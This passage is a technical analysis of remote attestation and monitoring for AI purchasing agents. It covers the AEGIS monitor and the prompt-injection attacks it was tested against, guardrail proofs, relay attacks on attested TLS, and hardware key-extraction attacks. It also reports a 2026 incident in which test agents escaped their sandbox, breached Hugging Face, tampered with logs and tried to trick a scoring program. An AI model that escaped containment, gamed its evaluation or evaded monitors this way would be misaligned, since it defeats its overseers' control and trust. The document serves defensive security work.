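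The supplier could use this method to check that every outgoing order has a registered delivery address. This would work much like a gateway with rules written by the supplier, and it also would not show whether the purchasing manager wanted the motors. Analysing the agent's code would not reveal what the model will do either, because Haldar and colleagues rely on the classes and types in Java code, and a model's weights contain nothing comparable.

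Alternatively, a certifier can examine a program in advance and confirm that versions with certain hashes have the property. The supplier could then check for the certificate instead of maintaining a long list of hashes, which would save it much of the upkeep. *Attestable Audit* (2026) credits Sadeghi and Stüble with the general principle, called property-based attestation.

However, the supplier now has to trust the certifier as well. According to *Attestable Audit*, it must either accept the certifier's claim that the running program was built from the reviewed source code, or obtain the source and rebuild the program itself. *PAL\*M* (2026), which applies property attestation to large generative models, likewise has the verifier obtain its reference values from a trusted authority. *Attestable Audit* would keep the vendor's code secret and show the verifier only a hash, the audit configuration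 and the verdicts. This would suit a buyer with a proprietary harness, but the verdicts cover only the properties the audit tested.

Proof-carrying code, an older idea, attaches to a program a mathematical proof that the recipient's computer can check. This removes the need for a certifier, but the proof effectively discloses the code. Somebody would also have to state the desired property precisely enough to prove it, and "the agent places only honest orders" is far too vague.

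*Mechanisms for Protecting Software Integrity in Networked Systems* (Kil, 2008) addresses attacks that corrupt a program's memory after the machine has measured the program. Kil's system, ReDAS, checks rules that the memory of an uncorrupted program always follows. For example, when a function finishes, the program must return to the instruction just after the call. Attackers often overwrite this return address to take control. ReDAS records violations using the TPM, so an attacker who later takes over the operating system cannot hide them. In Kil's tests, it raised no false alarms and slowed applications by 8% on average. Kil presented it as a first attempt and left open how to find all the rules worth checking.

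ReDAS might detect an intruder who takes over the buyer's harness through a memory error, but it would not detect the thief's document, because the harness's return addresses stay correct while the model reads the hidden instructions.

### Comparing an agent's actions with its job

AEGIS, which Li and colleagues built for computing clusters that many research groups share, monitors what an agent does while it works. Each agent gets a profile that specifies which files it may open, which addresses it may contact, how much data it may send and which tools it may use. The profile also covers running time and sharing data with other agents. A user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model infer it from the task description.

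AEGIS then works in four stages:

1. A monitor in the operating system's kernel intercepts six kinds of system call, the requests a program makes when it opens a file, for example, or connects to a network.
2. Once a second, by default, a collector on the same machine sends a signed summary to a central verifier.
3. The verifier compares the summary with the profile. It also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing to a file that another reads shortly afterwards.
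4. If it finds a violation, AEGIS slows the agent's job, cuts off its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials, depending on severity.

Li and colleagues ran four attacks on a single 256-core machine, three times each, and AEGIS detected all twelve.

| Attack | What happens | Rules broken | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files | An attacker plants instructions in a project's files | Forbidden file path, unauthorised network address | 68 bytes |
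| Shared machine | An attacker plants instructions in temporary storage that other users' jobs can read | Network rules | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | A tool returns hidden instructions to the agent | Access to sensitive files, limits on outgoing data | 519 bytes |
| Coordinated theft | One agent stores data where another collects it and sends it out | Forbidden file path, pattern across agents | 503 bytes |

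The median detection time was about 500 milliseconds for every attack, mostly because each attack began midway through a one-second reporting interval. Detection took about 50 milliseconds with ten reports a second and 5 seconds with one report every ten seconds. At the default setting, the verifier added less than 0.055% to the processor's load. The kernel monitor added more overhead. Reading files took 28% longer and opening them took 24% longer in tests that did nothing else. Li and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds.

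In simulations, AEGIS caught all four attacks, while three other kinds of defence caught two each and a fourth caught none. This suggests that no single type of rule is enough. When Li and colleagues reduced AEGIS to rules about file paths alone, it caught nothing.

The detection rates need more caution because the same researchers designed the attacks and the defence. In the simulations, AEGIS caught the compromised tool only when using a list of known injection patterns, which is off by default. It raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but the sample is so small that the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence, assuming the actions were independent). At that rate, a supplier that received 1,000 harmless orders a day would get about 70 false alarms a day.

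More importantly for the supplier, AEGIS would probably miss the order for 40 motors. The agent reads mail it is allowed to read, uses a permitted tool, contacts the supplier at a permitted address and sends very little data. The fraud is in the content of the order, which the profile has no rule about. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile.

AEGIS also detects violations only after they begin. Half a second is fast enough against a thief copying a terabyte of research data, but a request to change bank details can leave the buyer's server within milliseconds. The supplier could deal with this by holding such a request until it receives the buyer's next report. With one report a second, the delay would be only slightly more than a second.

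AEGIS assumes that the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler are trustworthy. That is reasonable for a cluster operator monitoring its own machines. But before relying on the reports, the supplier would need hardware evidence about the software that wrote them, as with TRACE records. Between companies, then, behavioural attestation would supplement ordinary attestation but couldn't replace it.

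### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies, and may be a fixed rule or another model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a way to prove that an agent's reply passed through a particular guardrail without revealing the agent. The TEE measures a wrapper program that contains the open-source guardrail. The developer then loads the private agent, which the TEE does not measure, and the wrapper passes the agent's messages through the guardrail. For each reply, the TEE signs the wrapper's hash together with a hash of the user's message and the reply.

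The supplier could use the same design to confirm, without seeing the agent's prompts, that the buyer had applied an agreed check to a particular order. The researchers tested their system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. In 210 trials, verification caught every attempt to alter the guardrail, the reply or the evidence. The guardrail and the agent ran 25% to 38% slower inside the TEE than outside it, and producing the evidence took another tenth of a second. The protected machine cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

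The guardrails were much less reliable than the proofs. One of them, Llama Guard 3, is a model that screens for unsafe content. In a test on chat messages, it missed 46% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it marked unsafe were harmless. The system would have issued a valid proof for each of these mistakes, so the researchers warn against presenting a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

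They identify two further weaknesses. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can practise on a copy until some wording gets through. If the agent can run its own commands inside the TEE, it may also be able to bypass the guardrail, so they suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code.

In the motors example, a model that looks for planted instructions might catch the thief's document or miss it, and the proof that the model ran would be valid either way. A rule that goods go only to registered addresses does not have this problem, because an address is either on the list or not. The supplier should therefore value proof of a simple rule much more than proof of a general safety filter.

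### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OPAQUE used the breach to argue for hardware evidence when it announced TRACE in August. Would attestation have made a difference?

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company was measuring its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had disabled certain safeguards so the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The agents got out and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the breach to its own test.

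Requiring attestation from visiting agents probably would not have protected Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset, followed by the use of credentials that the intruder collected inside. An attestation requirement protects only the access points where the company enforces it, and at no stage of this intrusion did an agent have to identify itself as one and ask for access.

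Hugging Face could in theory demand attestation from everyone who uploads a dataset. OpenAI's test machines might then have failed the check, but so would most researchers with ordinary laptops. Anyone with an approved machine could still have exploited the flaw in how datasets were processed.

Attestation between Hugging Face's own machines might have been more useful. If each internal service had accepted a credential only from the machine that was supposed to hold it, stolen credentials would have been less useful on other machines. An intruder who already controlled the right machine could still have used its credentials, because the machine's boot measurements would not have changed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends more ordinary measures: giving each account only the permissions it needs, using short-lived credentials and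 monitoring the accounts that machines use.

At least at the start, perfect evidence from OpenAI's test machines would have shown the intended models running in the intended environment, with some safeguards off as planned, so it would not have revealed a problem either. A company that required production safeguards could have refused such an agent, but only if the agent had requested access at a point where the company checked for them.

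The main failure was in the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (whether models pursue the aims their developers intend) as of security. A monitor like AEGIS might have detected the agents contacting forbidden systems early on. But the agents later took control of parts of the test environment, and Li and colleagues say their design does not solve the problem of an attacker with full control of a machine.

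OPAQUE correctly argues that written policies and sandbox settings do not by themselves prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did. The incident supports this. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of an independent investigation, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs while trying to trick the test's scoring program. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had to work at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to form their own view of what the models had done (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Records that the agents could not alter unnoticed would have given outsiders more reliable evidence to start from, although the records might not have explained why the agents acted as they did.

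But more evidence might not have stopped the breach. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, so part of the problem was that nobody acted on the evidence the company already had. Hugging Face could not have demanded the records, because when it disclosed the breach on 16 July it did not know which model was behind it. OPAQUE's argument is therefore a good reason for companies that run powerful agents to keep protected records, but a much weaker reason for a supplier to refuse orders that arrive without attestation.

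## Attesting one action, step by step

Suppose the buyer's purchasing agent wants to order 500 motors at $300 each, and the supplier demands attestation for orders this large. The buyer's harness runs in a TEE, and the two companies have already agreed on an acceptable harness version and settings. The agent submits the order in the usual way, and the supplier's ordering system puts it on hold. Five more messages follow:

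| Message | From and to | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Supplier to buyer | A nonce, the claims the buyer must prove, the accepted evidence formats, a deadline |
| Evidence | Buyer to supplier | The measurements, a hash of the order and nonce, the hardware's signature, the chip's certificates |
| Request for a check | Supplier to verifier | The evidence and the hash the supplier expects |
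| Attestation result | Verifier to supplier | The identity of the buyer's TEE, a judgement on each claim, the time, the verifier's signature |
| Reply | Supplier to buyer | An order number, or a refusal with the reason |

### The supplier's challenge

The nonce is a long random number that the supplier uses only once. Without it, an intruder on the buyer's server could send old evidence from before he changed the harness. The supplier stores the nonce with the order and sets a short deadline, perhaps two minutes.

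A fault in the supplier's random-number software can make it issue the same nonce twice. Old evidence may then pass as new, and the order will look normal. The supplier's records will show the repetition, so the ordering system should compare each nonce with earlier ones before sending it.

### The buyer's evidence

The evidence has to cover this particular order as well as the machine. A TEE's evidence includes a field that the software inside can fill with data of its choice. The harness fills it with a hash of the nonce and the order together:

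$$d = H(\text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{order})$$

The hardware signs *d* along with the measurement of the harness. The supplier then computes *d* itself from the nonce it sent and the order it has on hold. If someone changed the delivery address on the way, the two values will differ and the supplier will refuse the order.

Signing each order with the key created inside the TEE at startup takes less work, because one piece of hardware evidence can then cover thousands of orders. But anyone who steals that key can sign any order. If the hardware signs each order's hash, the stolen key isn't enough to forge one. For an order worth $150,000, the extra hardware signature seems worthwhile. The proof-of-guardrail system already produces one for every reply.

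Both methods still depend on the harness claim, because malicious software in a TEE could get the hardware to sign the hash of a fraudulent order.

Honest orders will most often fail here because the two companies hash slightly different text. If the buyer's software writes the price as "300" and the supplier's rewrites it as "300.00", the supplier will see valid signatures and correct measurements but an order hash that doesn't match. The supplier can prevent this by hashing the message exactly as the buyer sent it.

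### The verifier's result

The verifier checks the chip's signature and certificates, compares the measurements with its reference values, and confirms the order hash. It then signs a result. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common format for these results. It was a draft from the IETF's attestation group, and the August 2023 version expired in March 2024.

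In this format, the verifier puts each judgement into one of four tiers. "Affirming" means that it supported the claim, "warning" that it found cause for concern, and "contraindicated" that it judged the machine untrustworthy in this respect. "None" means that it made no judgement. Separate codes within "none" show whether the evidence was insufficient, the verifier couldn't interpret it, or the verifier malfunctioned, so the supplier can tell a broken verifier from an untrustworthy machine. The supplier might answer a price query despite a warning, but hold the order for 500 motors unless every judgement is affirming.

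Most failures at this point will probably come from outdated reference values. If the buyer installs a security patch on Tuesday and the verifier still has Monday's hash, every order from that buyer will then fail on the same claim. An intruder on one server would usually cause failures from that server alone. But an attacker who controls the buyer's software releases would also change every machine at once, so the supplier should confirm the new hash with the buyer before approving it.

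### The supplier's decision and record

The supplier combines the result with its checks on identity, delegation and authorisation. It then accepts the order, or refuses it and gives a reason so that an honest buyer can fix the fault.

The supplier should keep the order, the nonce, the full evidence, the signed result, and the versions of the policy and reference values it used. A record of only "passed" would be of little use if the buyer later denied placing the order. A different verifier could repeat the check with the full evidence.

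The dangerous failure is an ordering system that accepts orders whenever it can't reach the verifier, perhaps because someone wanted to keep sales going during an outage. A thief then only has to cause an outage to bypass attestation. The supplier can detect this by searching daily for large orders it accepted without an attestation result.

### Passport or background check

In this exchange, the supplier receives the evidence and has the verifier check it. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, after an employer who contacts a job applicant's former schools. In their passport model, the buyer's server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to suppliers until it expires.

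The passport model suits frequent actions. If the agent sends 2,000 price queries a day and each passport lasts an hour, the verifier makes 24 checks instead of 2,000. The supplier can also keep answering queries during a short verifier outage. The supplier never sees the raw evidence, which may reveal details of the buyer's software.

For a rare action, the passport model saves almost no work, because the verifier makes about one check either way. The supplier would also rely on a result that might be an hour old. The background-check model is therefore better for the large order and for any change of bank details. The same supplier can use passports for routine requests and a fresh check for the few that could cause a large loss.

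To guard against a thief copying a passport, Voit and colleagues require the buyer's TEE to add its own signature over the verifier's. They also describe a bundle that contains one freshness value from the verifier, another from the relying party, and enough information to work out the time between them. The supplier can then accept a 50-minute-old result for a price query but refuse it for an order.

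Clock errors often cause trouble with passports. If the buyer's clock runs ten minutes slow, its server will keep presenting each passport for ten minutes after it expires. The supplier will see a ten-minute run of refusals roughly once an hour.

### Accepting another company's verifier

The supplier has to decide whose verification results it will accept. If the buyer runs the verifier on an ordinary server, accepting a signed result again means trusting the buyer's word, so the supplier will prefer its own verifier or an outside firm's.

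King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, describe how two trust domains can accept each other's credentials. Their document is an individual IETF draft from March 2026, and that version expired in September. Each domain must define:

- its trust anchors, the keys or certificates from which it starts when it checks a credential
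- which types of credential it accepts, and at what level of assurance
- how it issues, replaces and revokes credentials
- what records it requires of actions between domains

In their reference sequence, the agent gives its company's gateway a token and a statement of what it intends to do. The gateway exchanges the token for one that is valid in the other domain and grants only the permissions the task needs. The gateway and the receiving side both check whether anyone has revoked the credentials, and a separate service stores the audit records.

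The two companies could treat verifiers the way King and colleagues treat trust anchors for agents' credentials. Their contract could list which verifiers each side accepts, which chip makers' certificates count, who publishes the reference values, and whom to call when a key leaks. For each verifier, it should list a long-lived root key that certifies the short-lived keys used to sign results, because King and colleagues recommend that agents' credentials last hours or days, and nobody will amend a contract that often.

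Voit and colleagues add that a relying party may trust a verifier only for some types of TEE. An outside firm, for example, might know Intel's evidence well but Amazon's poorly.

The supplier must also decide how far to trust the buyer's cloud company. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (2026), Spina, Warner and colleagues distinguish evidence that leads directly to the chip maker from evidence that passes through the cloud provider or a vendor's online service. The document is a public review draft from two companies and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The strictest of its three policies accepts only evidence that leads directly to the chip maker. That policy seems a reasonable starting point because the supplier didn't choose the buyer's cloud company, but it may exclude some honest buyers.

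If a verifier changes its root key without telling the supplier, results for every buyer that uses the verifier will fail at once with an unknown signer. A stolen verifier key is much harder to notice, because the thief's results will have valid signatures. Spina and colleagues propose recording results in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. The supplier could then look for results it received that never appeared in the log.

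### Binding to the connection

Evidence can also be bound to the connection that carries the order. Two computers open a TLS connection with a handshake, in which they agree on encryption keys and at least the server usually proves its identity with a certificate. In "attested TLS", one side also presents attestation evidence linked to the connection. Spina and colleagues require this evidence to contain a cryptographic commitment to the session's public key, and the receiving side must reject the connection if the commitment doesn't match the key.

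The link breaks when another machine ends the encrypted connection before it reaches the server. At many companies, a load balancer decrypts incoming traffic and opens a new connection to a server behind it. Spina and colleagues say this problem affects most real deployments. They recommend load balancers that pass the traffic on without decrypting it, or a second encrypted channel inside the first. The hash of the order doesn't have this problem because it travels with the order, so the supplier's ordering system can check it behind any number of load balancers.

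Two features that speed up TLS can cause problems for attestation. The first lets a client send data with its first message, and an attacker can copy that data and send it again. Spina and colleagues would disable this feature, or reject data sent this way, on connections that rely on attestation. The second resumes an earlier session, so the supplier may be relying on evidence from the original handshake.

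Software can also begin to send data before the check has finished. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which lets the handshake begin but holds back everything after the client's first message until attestation succeeds. If attestation fails, TLSLatch drops the held data. The supplier needs a similar rule for orders, reserving no stock until the attestation result arrives. If it breaks the rule, its records will show reservations timestamped before the results they depended on.

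### Diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS

Research published in 2026 found serious weaknesses in the most common ways of linking evidence to a connection.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS and TLS-a, an IETF draft. Both protocols put attestation evidence where TLS normally has the server's certificate, so the client can confirm that a genuine TEE is running the right software, but not whose TEE it is. An attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. If an attacker has broken into one such TEE anywhere, every connection that relies on the protocol is at risk.

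*TEE Anchor* (2026) takes a milder view of diversion, which under its assumptions is a threat only if it leads to a machine that the attacker can physically tamper with. The paper's proposed remedy is proof of which organisation owns the machine. A supplier needs that proof anyway, since a thief could run the vendor's standard harness in his own rented TEE.

The second finding concerns relay attacks, in which a client accepts evidence from one machine while it is connected to another. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests of seven ways to bind evidence during the handshake, all of which failed. The methods used random numbers from the client, a value derived from the early part of the handshake, the server's public key, or combinations of these. The researchers modelled each method in ProVerif, a program that searches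 a protocol for possible attacks, assuming that the underlying cryptography works.

The best-known result is CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The flaw is in Cocos AI, a system for running AI on protected hardware. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. An attacker must first extract a temporary private key that the server uses in the handshake. The evidence is bound to that key but not to the connection, so an attacker who has the key can carry out a relay attack.

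Sardar and colleagues told the first vendor about the flaw in October 2025 and the IETF in January 2026. By September, the affected projects had responded very differently:

| Product or document | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published its first advisory on 23 March and two more, each rated 9.1, on 16 August |
| Code from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Its maintainers archived it on 22 July |
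| The IETF draft on attestation in TLS | Its authors withdrew it on 23 July |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | The company published an advisory on 29 July, but Sardar and colleagues still list the product as vulnerable |
| Privasys | Published advisories on 3 September and moved two software libraries to a different method the next day |
| Meta's Private Processing, used with WhatsApp | Sardar and colleagues still list it as vulnerable |

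In the abstract of a related talk, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar says that the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system extensively but missed the relay attacks. One of the August advisories for Cocos AI describes a simpler mistake, in which the software could accept evidence whose binding field was empty.

The IETF's SEAT group, which works on attested TLS, hasn't agreed on an answer. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported in July that the group was bringing formal verification into its standards. A newer draft changes how evidence is bound during the handshake and adds a second attestation afterwards. Sardar and colleagues think the new binding is still vulnerable because it includes no secret shared by the two ends of the connection. They want developers to attest only after the handshake.

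They also have a stake in the outcome, since Sardar presents a rival proposal for post-handshake attestation, which is still undergoing formal analysis. But several vendors accepted the findings, and Cocos AI describes them as showing that all current implementations of handshake attestation were vulnerable.

The remaining disagreement is largely about how likely the key is to leak. *TEE Anchor* and Spina and colleagues both argue that binding evidence to a server's certificate or public key protects the connection, which is reasonable as long as the private key stays inside the TEE. Sardar and colleagues point out that software inside the protected machine usually generates this key, so weak random numbers or a cloned machine could expose it even if the chip works perfectly. In late March, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) listed no known exploitation of the flaw.

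The researchers modelled a server that attests to a client, but in the order for 500 motors, the buyer's agent is a client that attests to the supplier's server. They make no claims about that case, so the supplier should treat the results as a warning, not as proof that its own connections are vulnerable. The supplier can also rely less on the connection if the hardware signs the hash of the order, because an attacker who relays the message can then deliver only the order that the harness approved. The attacker might still read the order, so this method protects the supplier's stock better than the buyer's privacy.

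A successful relay leaves few traces, because the evidence is genuine. The supplier might notice that an order arrived from an unfamiliar network address, or that the certificate and the attestation result contain different identities. Unless it compares these identities automatically, it will probably learn of the attack from the buyer.

### How long a result stays good

Some time always passes between the check and the action. If the verifier approves the order at 10:00 and the truck leaves at 16:00, an intruder could take over the buyer's server in between.

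For this order, the delay before the check is more worrying than the delay after it. The hash fixes the order's contents at 10:00, so someone who breaks in at noon can't change them. But while a nonce proves that the hardware signed the evidence recently, the measurement inside may date from when the harness started three weeks ago, in which case it won't show that an intruder altered the running program last week.

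Continuous attestation tries to close this gap. Spina and colleagues propose that software inside the TEE regularly check the operating system's kernel and the behaviour of running programs, as well as the hardware and the installed software. A component inside or next to the TEE compares the findings with reference values, and a publisher sends signed results to the other party. The raw data stays inside, partly for privacy and partly because one kernel check may cover gigabytes of memory.

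The framework has several rules about time:

- Each result carries a counter that only goes up, and the receiving side rejects any number it has already passed.
- If reports stop for twice the normal interval, the machine counts as failed.
- An approval should not outlive the evidence behind it, and a failed check cancels every outstanding approval at once.
- After a restart, the machine must pass a complete new check.
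- The receiving side should be able to request an immediate check.

Suppose the buyer's server reports every five minutes. An intrusion that triggers an alarm will appear in the next report, at most five minutes later. If the intruder stops the reports, the supplier will treat the server as failed ten minutes after the last one. With one-hour passports and no reports, an intruder arriving at a random moment would have half an hour on average before the next check, and that check might measure only the original files.

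Packing 500 motors takes time, so the supplier could also request a second check just before the truck leaves and hold the shipment if the buyer's server now fails. The second check can't prove that the server was healthy at 10:00, but it might reveal an intrusion that the first check missed. For a change of bank details, the supplier would have to add a waiting period to get the same benefit.

More frequent checks also create more false alarms. The counter stops whether the network link has broken or an intruder has silenced the reports, and the supplier can't tell which has happened. It makes more sense to hold the order and phone the buyer than to cancel it. If reports resume with the next number in sequence, the cause was probably the network. If the counter has gone back to its starting value, the server has restarted, and the supplier should demand a new check before it ships the motors.

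## How far the hardware evidence can be trusted

Every check on the order for 500 motors depends on a secret key in the buyer's processor. Someone who copies that key can sign evidence for any harness, nonce or order, and the verifier will approve it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed they could extract such secrets from Intel and AMD servers, in one case without touching the machine.

### From the chip to the certificate

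A verifier that checks evidence from an Intel TDX machine follows a chain of signatures. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe how Intel builds it:

1. The processor derives a certification key from a secret inside the chip and the version of its firmware, the built-in software beneath the operating system.
2. Intel issues a certificate for the public half of that key.
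3. A small Intel program on the machine creates another key, the attestation key, and a companion program signs it with the certification key.
4. The attestation key signs the evidence, including the harness's measurement and the hash of the order.

A thief who gets the certification key can approve attestation keys of his own, and Intel's certificate will cover those too.

The firmware version matters because old firmware has known flaws. If evidence merely stated a version number, an attacker could install old firmware, break into it and claim to be up to date. AMD's protection against this uses a chain of hashes, which Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain. Each chip holds a root seed, $s_{255}$, and hashes it repeatedly to produce a seed for each lower version number:

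$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

In simplified form, firmware at version 10 receives the seed $s_{10}$, from which its signing key is derived. That firmware can compute the seeds for version 9 and below but not for version 11, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. The scheme fails completely if someone obtains the root seed.

A TEE encrypts its memory, but the memory modules sit outside the processor, where anyone who can open the server can reach them. The remaining condition for the evidence to be sound is that such a person can't extract a key by watching that memory, or change what it holds.

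### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Three attacks published in 2025 broke this assumption with an interposer, a device placed between the processor and a memory module. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. Another of the attacks, Battering RAM, needed a $50 device, according to Rankiteo's *Intel Corporation*, and SecurityWeek reported that it worked against Intel and AMD. The attack times in the table come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs.

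SGX is Intel's older TEE, which protects a single program, and SEV-SNP is AMD's TEE for virtual machines.

| Attack | Products | Access and equipment | False evidence? | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX, older DDR4 memory | Physical access, under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Yes | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD, DDR4 memory | Physical access, $50 | Possible on Intel, since it exposes attestation keys | Intel: out of scope, but a protection in newer chips helps |
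| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia, current DDR5 memory | Physical access, under $1,000, about 15 minutes | Yes for Intel and Nvidia; on AMD, the researchers took a program's signing key | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| TDXRay (April 2026) | Intel TDX | Control of the host's software | None reported; it reveals private data | Intel: careful programming inside the TEE prevents it |
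| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (May 2026) | AMD EPYC Milan processors | Control of the host's software and stored firmware | Yes, for any firmware version | AMD acknowledged MilanLaunchy and issued a security brief |

TEE.fail is the most worrying of the physical attacks because it works on current, fully updated servers. Chuang and colleagues took the certification key from an Intel machine with the highest trust rating and could then sign evidence for software running with no protection. They also presented Nvidia's evidence from another computer as if it came from their own. A buyer could do the same to make an unprotected model look protected.

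The AMD result is narrower, but it shows that an attacker could steal the key that the buyer's harness uses to sign orders. Requiring the hardware's signature on each order would still stop the attacker, unless they also had the chip's key.

BadFuse needs no physical access. Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root seed from Milan processors, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP, and they have published the code. Attestation is supposed to stop an intruder with complete control of a server, but such an intruder could carry out this attack from another country.

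### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD don't dispute the physical attacks, but they say their products were never meant to stop them. Intel points to a 2021 publication that described the limits of its memory encryption. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation.

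Intel also decided not to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, so a supplier that relies on the public catalogue of flaws to update its rules would have received no alert.

The makers' position is consistent with their technical documents, but some advertising claimed broader protection. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), Nvidia claimed that its product protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". The supplier should follow the technical documents and Intel's advice that relying parties should understand how well each machine is physically protected.

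The underlying weakness will remain for as long as the current servers are in use. Their memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, and an observer can learn from the repetitions. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions, cannot fix this. Intel's earlier SGX on personal computers did not have the weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version can protect a terabyte.

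### When the operator is the one under test

Chip makers designed server TEEs mainly for customers who rent machines in someone else's data centre. The TEE keeps out malicious software on the host but relies on the data centre to keep strangers away from the hardware. If the supplier demands attestation from a server in the buyer's own building, the buyer being tested also controls physical access to that server.

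Blockchain networks ran into this problem first, because strangers often run their machines and can profit from cheating. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, a system that handles millions of dollars a month for Ethereum users, and showed that a dishonest operator could read its secret settings and trade ahead of users without being detected.

For the supplier, the danger depends on who the attacker is:

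- An intruder who breaks into the buyer's server over the internet can't attach an interposer. Attestation still works against him, unless the server has a processor with a flaw like Milan's.
- A thief who has stolen the buyer's credentials can buy his own server, extract its key and sign evidence that describes the buyer's approved harness. A supplier that accepts any genuine Intel chip will accept his order.
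- An employee with access to the buyer's server room can attack the buyer's own chip.
- The buyer's management has little reason to forge its own orders, since the buyer would have to pay for the motors. It might have a reason to keep a confidential price list that its agent promised to delete.

The supplier can fairly easily stop the thief who uses his own server. Intel's evidence includes an identifier for the individual processor, so the two companies can list the buyer's processors in their contract and the supplier can refuse all others. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists. A list doesn't stop the employee in the server room, because the buyer's processor is on it.

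### An agent in a large provider's data centre

The supplier has better protection if the buyer's harness runs at a large cloud provider. An attacker would have to get past guards and biometric locks, attach a device to the right server and remove it unnoticed. The provider's staff could do this more easily, but the provider has almost nothing to gain from a fraudulent order for motors. Rezabek and colleagues similarly argue that a provider that attacked its own machines would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

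The supplier then trusts the chip maker for the processor and the cloud provider for the building, the staff and much of the surrounding software. It no longer has to trust the buyer with the hardware. But it needs proof that the harness runs in the cloud provider's building, which ordinary TEE evidence doesn't give.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares what the providers offered when the post appeared in 2026:

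- Amazon signs the evidence for its Nitro Enclaves itself, so a valid signature also confirms the location. The supplier has to trust Amazon for everything, since Nitro doesn't encrypt memory against Amazon's own staff.
- Microsoft adds a certificate which shows that the machine is in Azure. However, the Intel measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, and the buyer's system has to be checked separately.
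- Google provided no signed statement of location for ordinary Intel and AMD virtual machines. Someone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and produce evidence that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a remedy.
- Smaller hosts such as OVH and OpenMetal also provided no such statement.

Rezabek and colleagues propose combining the TEE's evidence with a quote from a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. Their protocol ties both to the same physical machine, so an attacker can't pair a cloud machine's TPM quote with evidence from a TEE at home. If the link to the provider fails, the supplier still has the ordinary TEE evidence.

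Intel employees have drafted a simpler approach. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier checks that the machine identifier in the statement matches the one in the evidence. Intel has published open-source tools for creating and checking these statements, but AMD has announced no equivalent, according to the forum post.

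The supplier should check who signed the statement. A large cloud provider's signature is useful evidence that the machine is physically protected, but the buyer's signature only confirms that the buyer controls the machine.

Spina and colleagues' policy of relying only on the chip maker doesn't cover the building that houses the hardware, so for a large order the supplier should want the provider's statement of location as well as the chip maker's evidence.

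### Firmware updates and revocation

When researchers find an ordinary firmware flaw, the chip maker can release a fix and raise the version number. An updated chip then derives a new signing key, and the verifier stops accepting older versions. Intel calls this process TCB Recovery. The TCB, or trusted computing base, is the hardware and software that security depends on. AMD's updates can take effect at a restart or while the server is running.

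Honest buyers need time to install an update, so the supplier could allow a 30-day grace period for price queries but none for changes of bank details.

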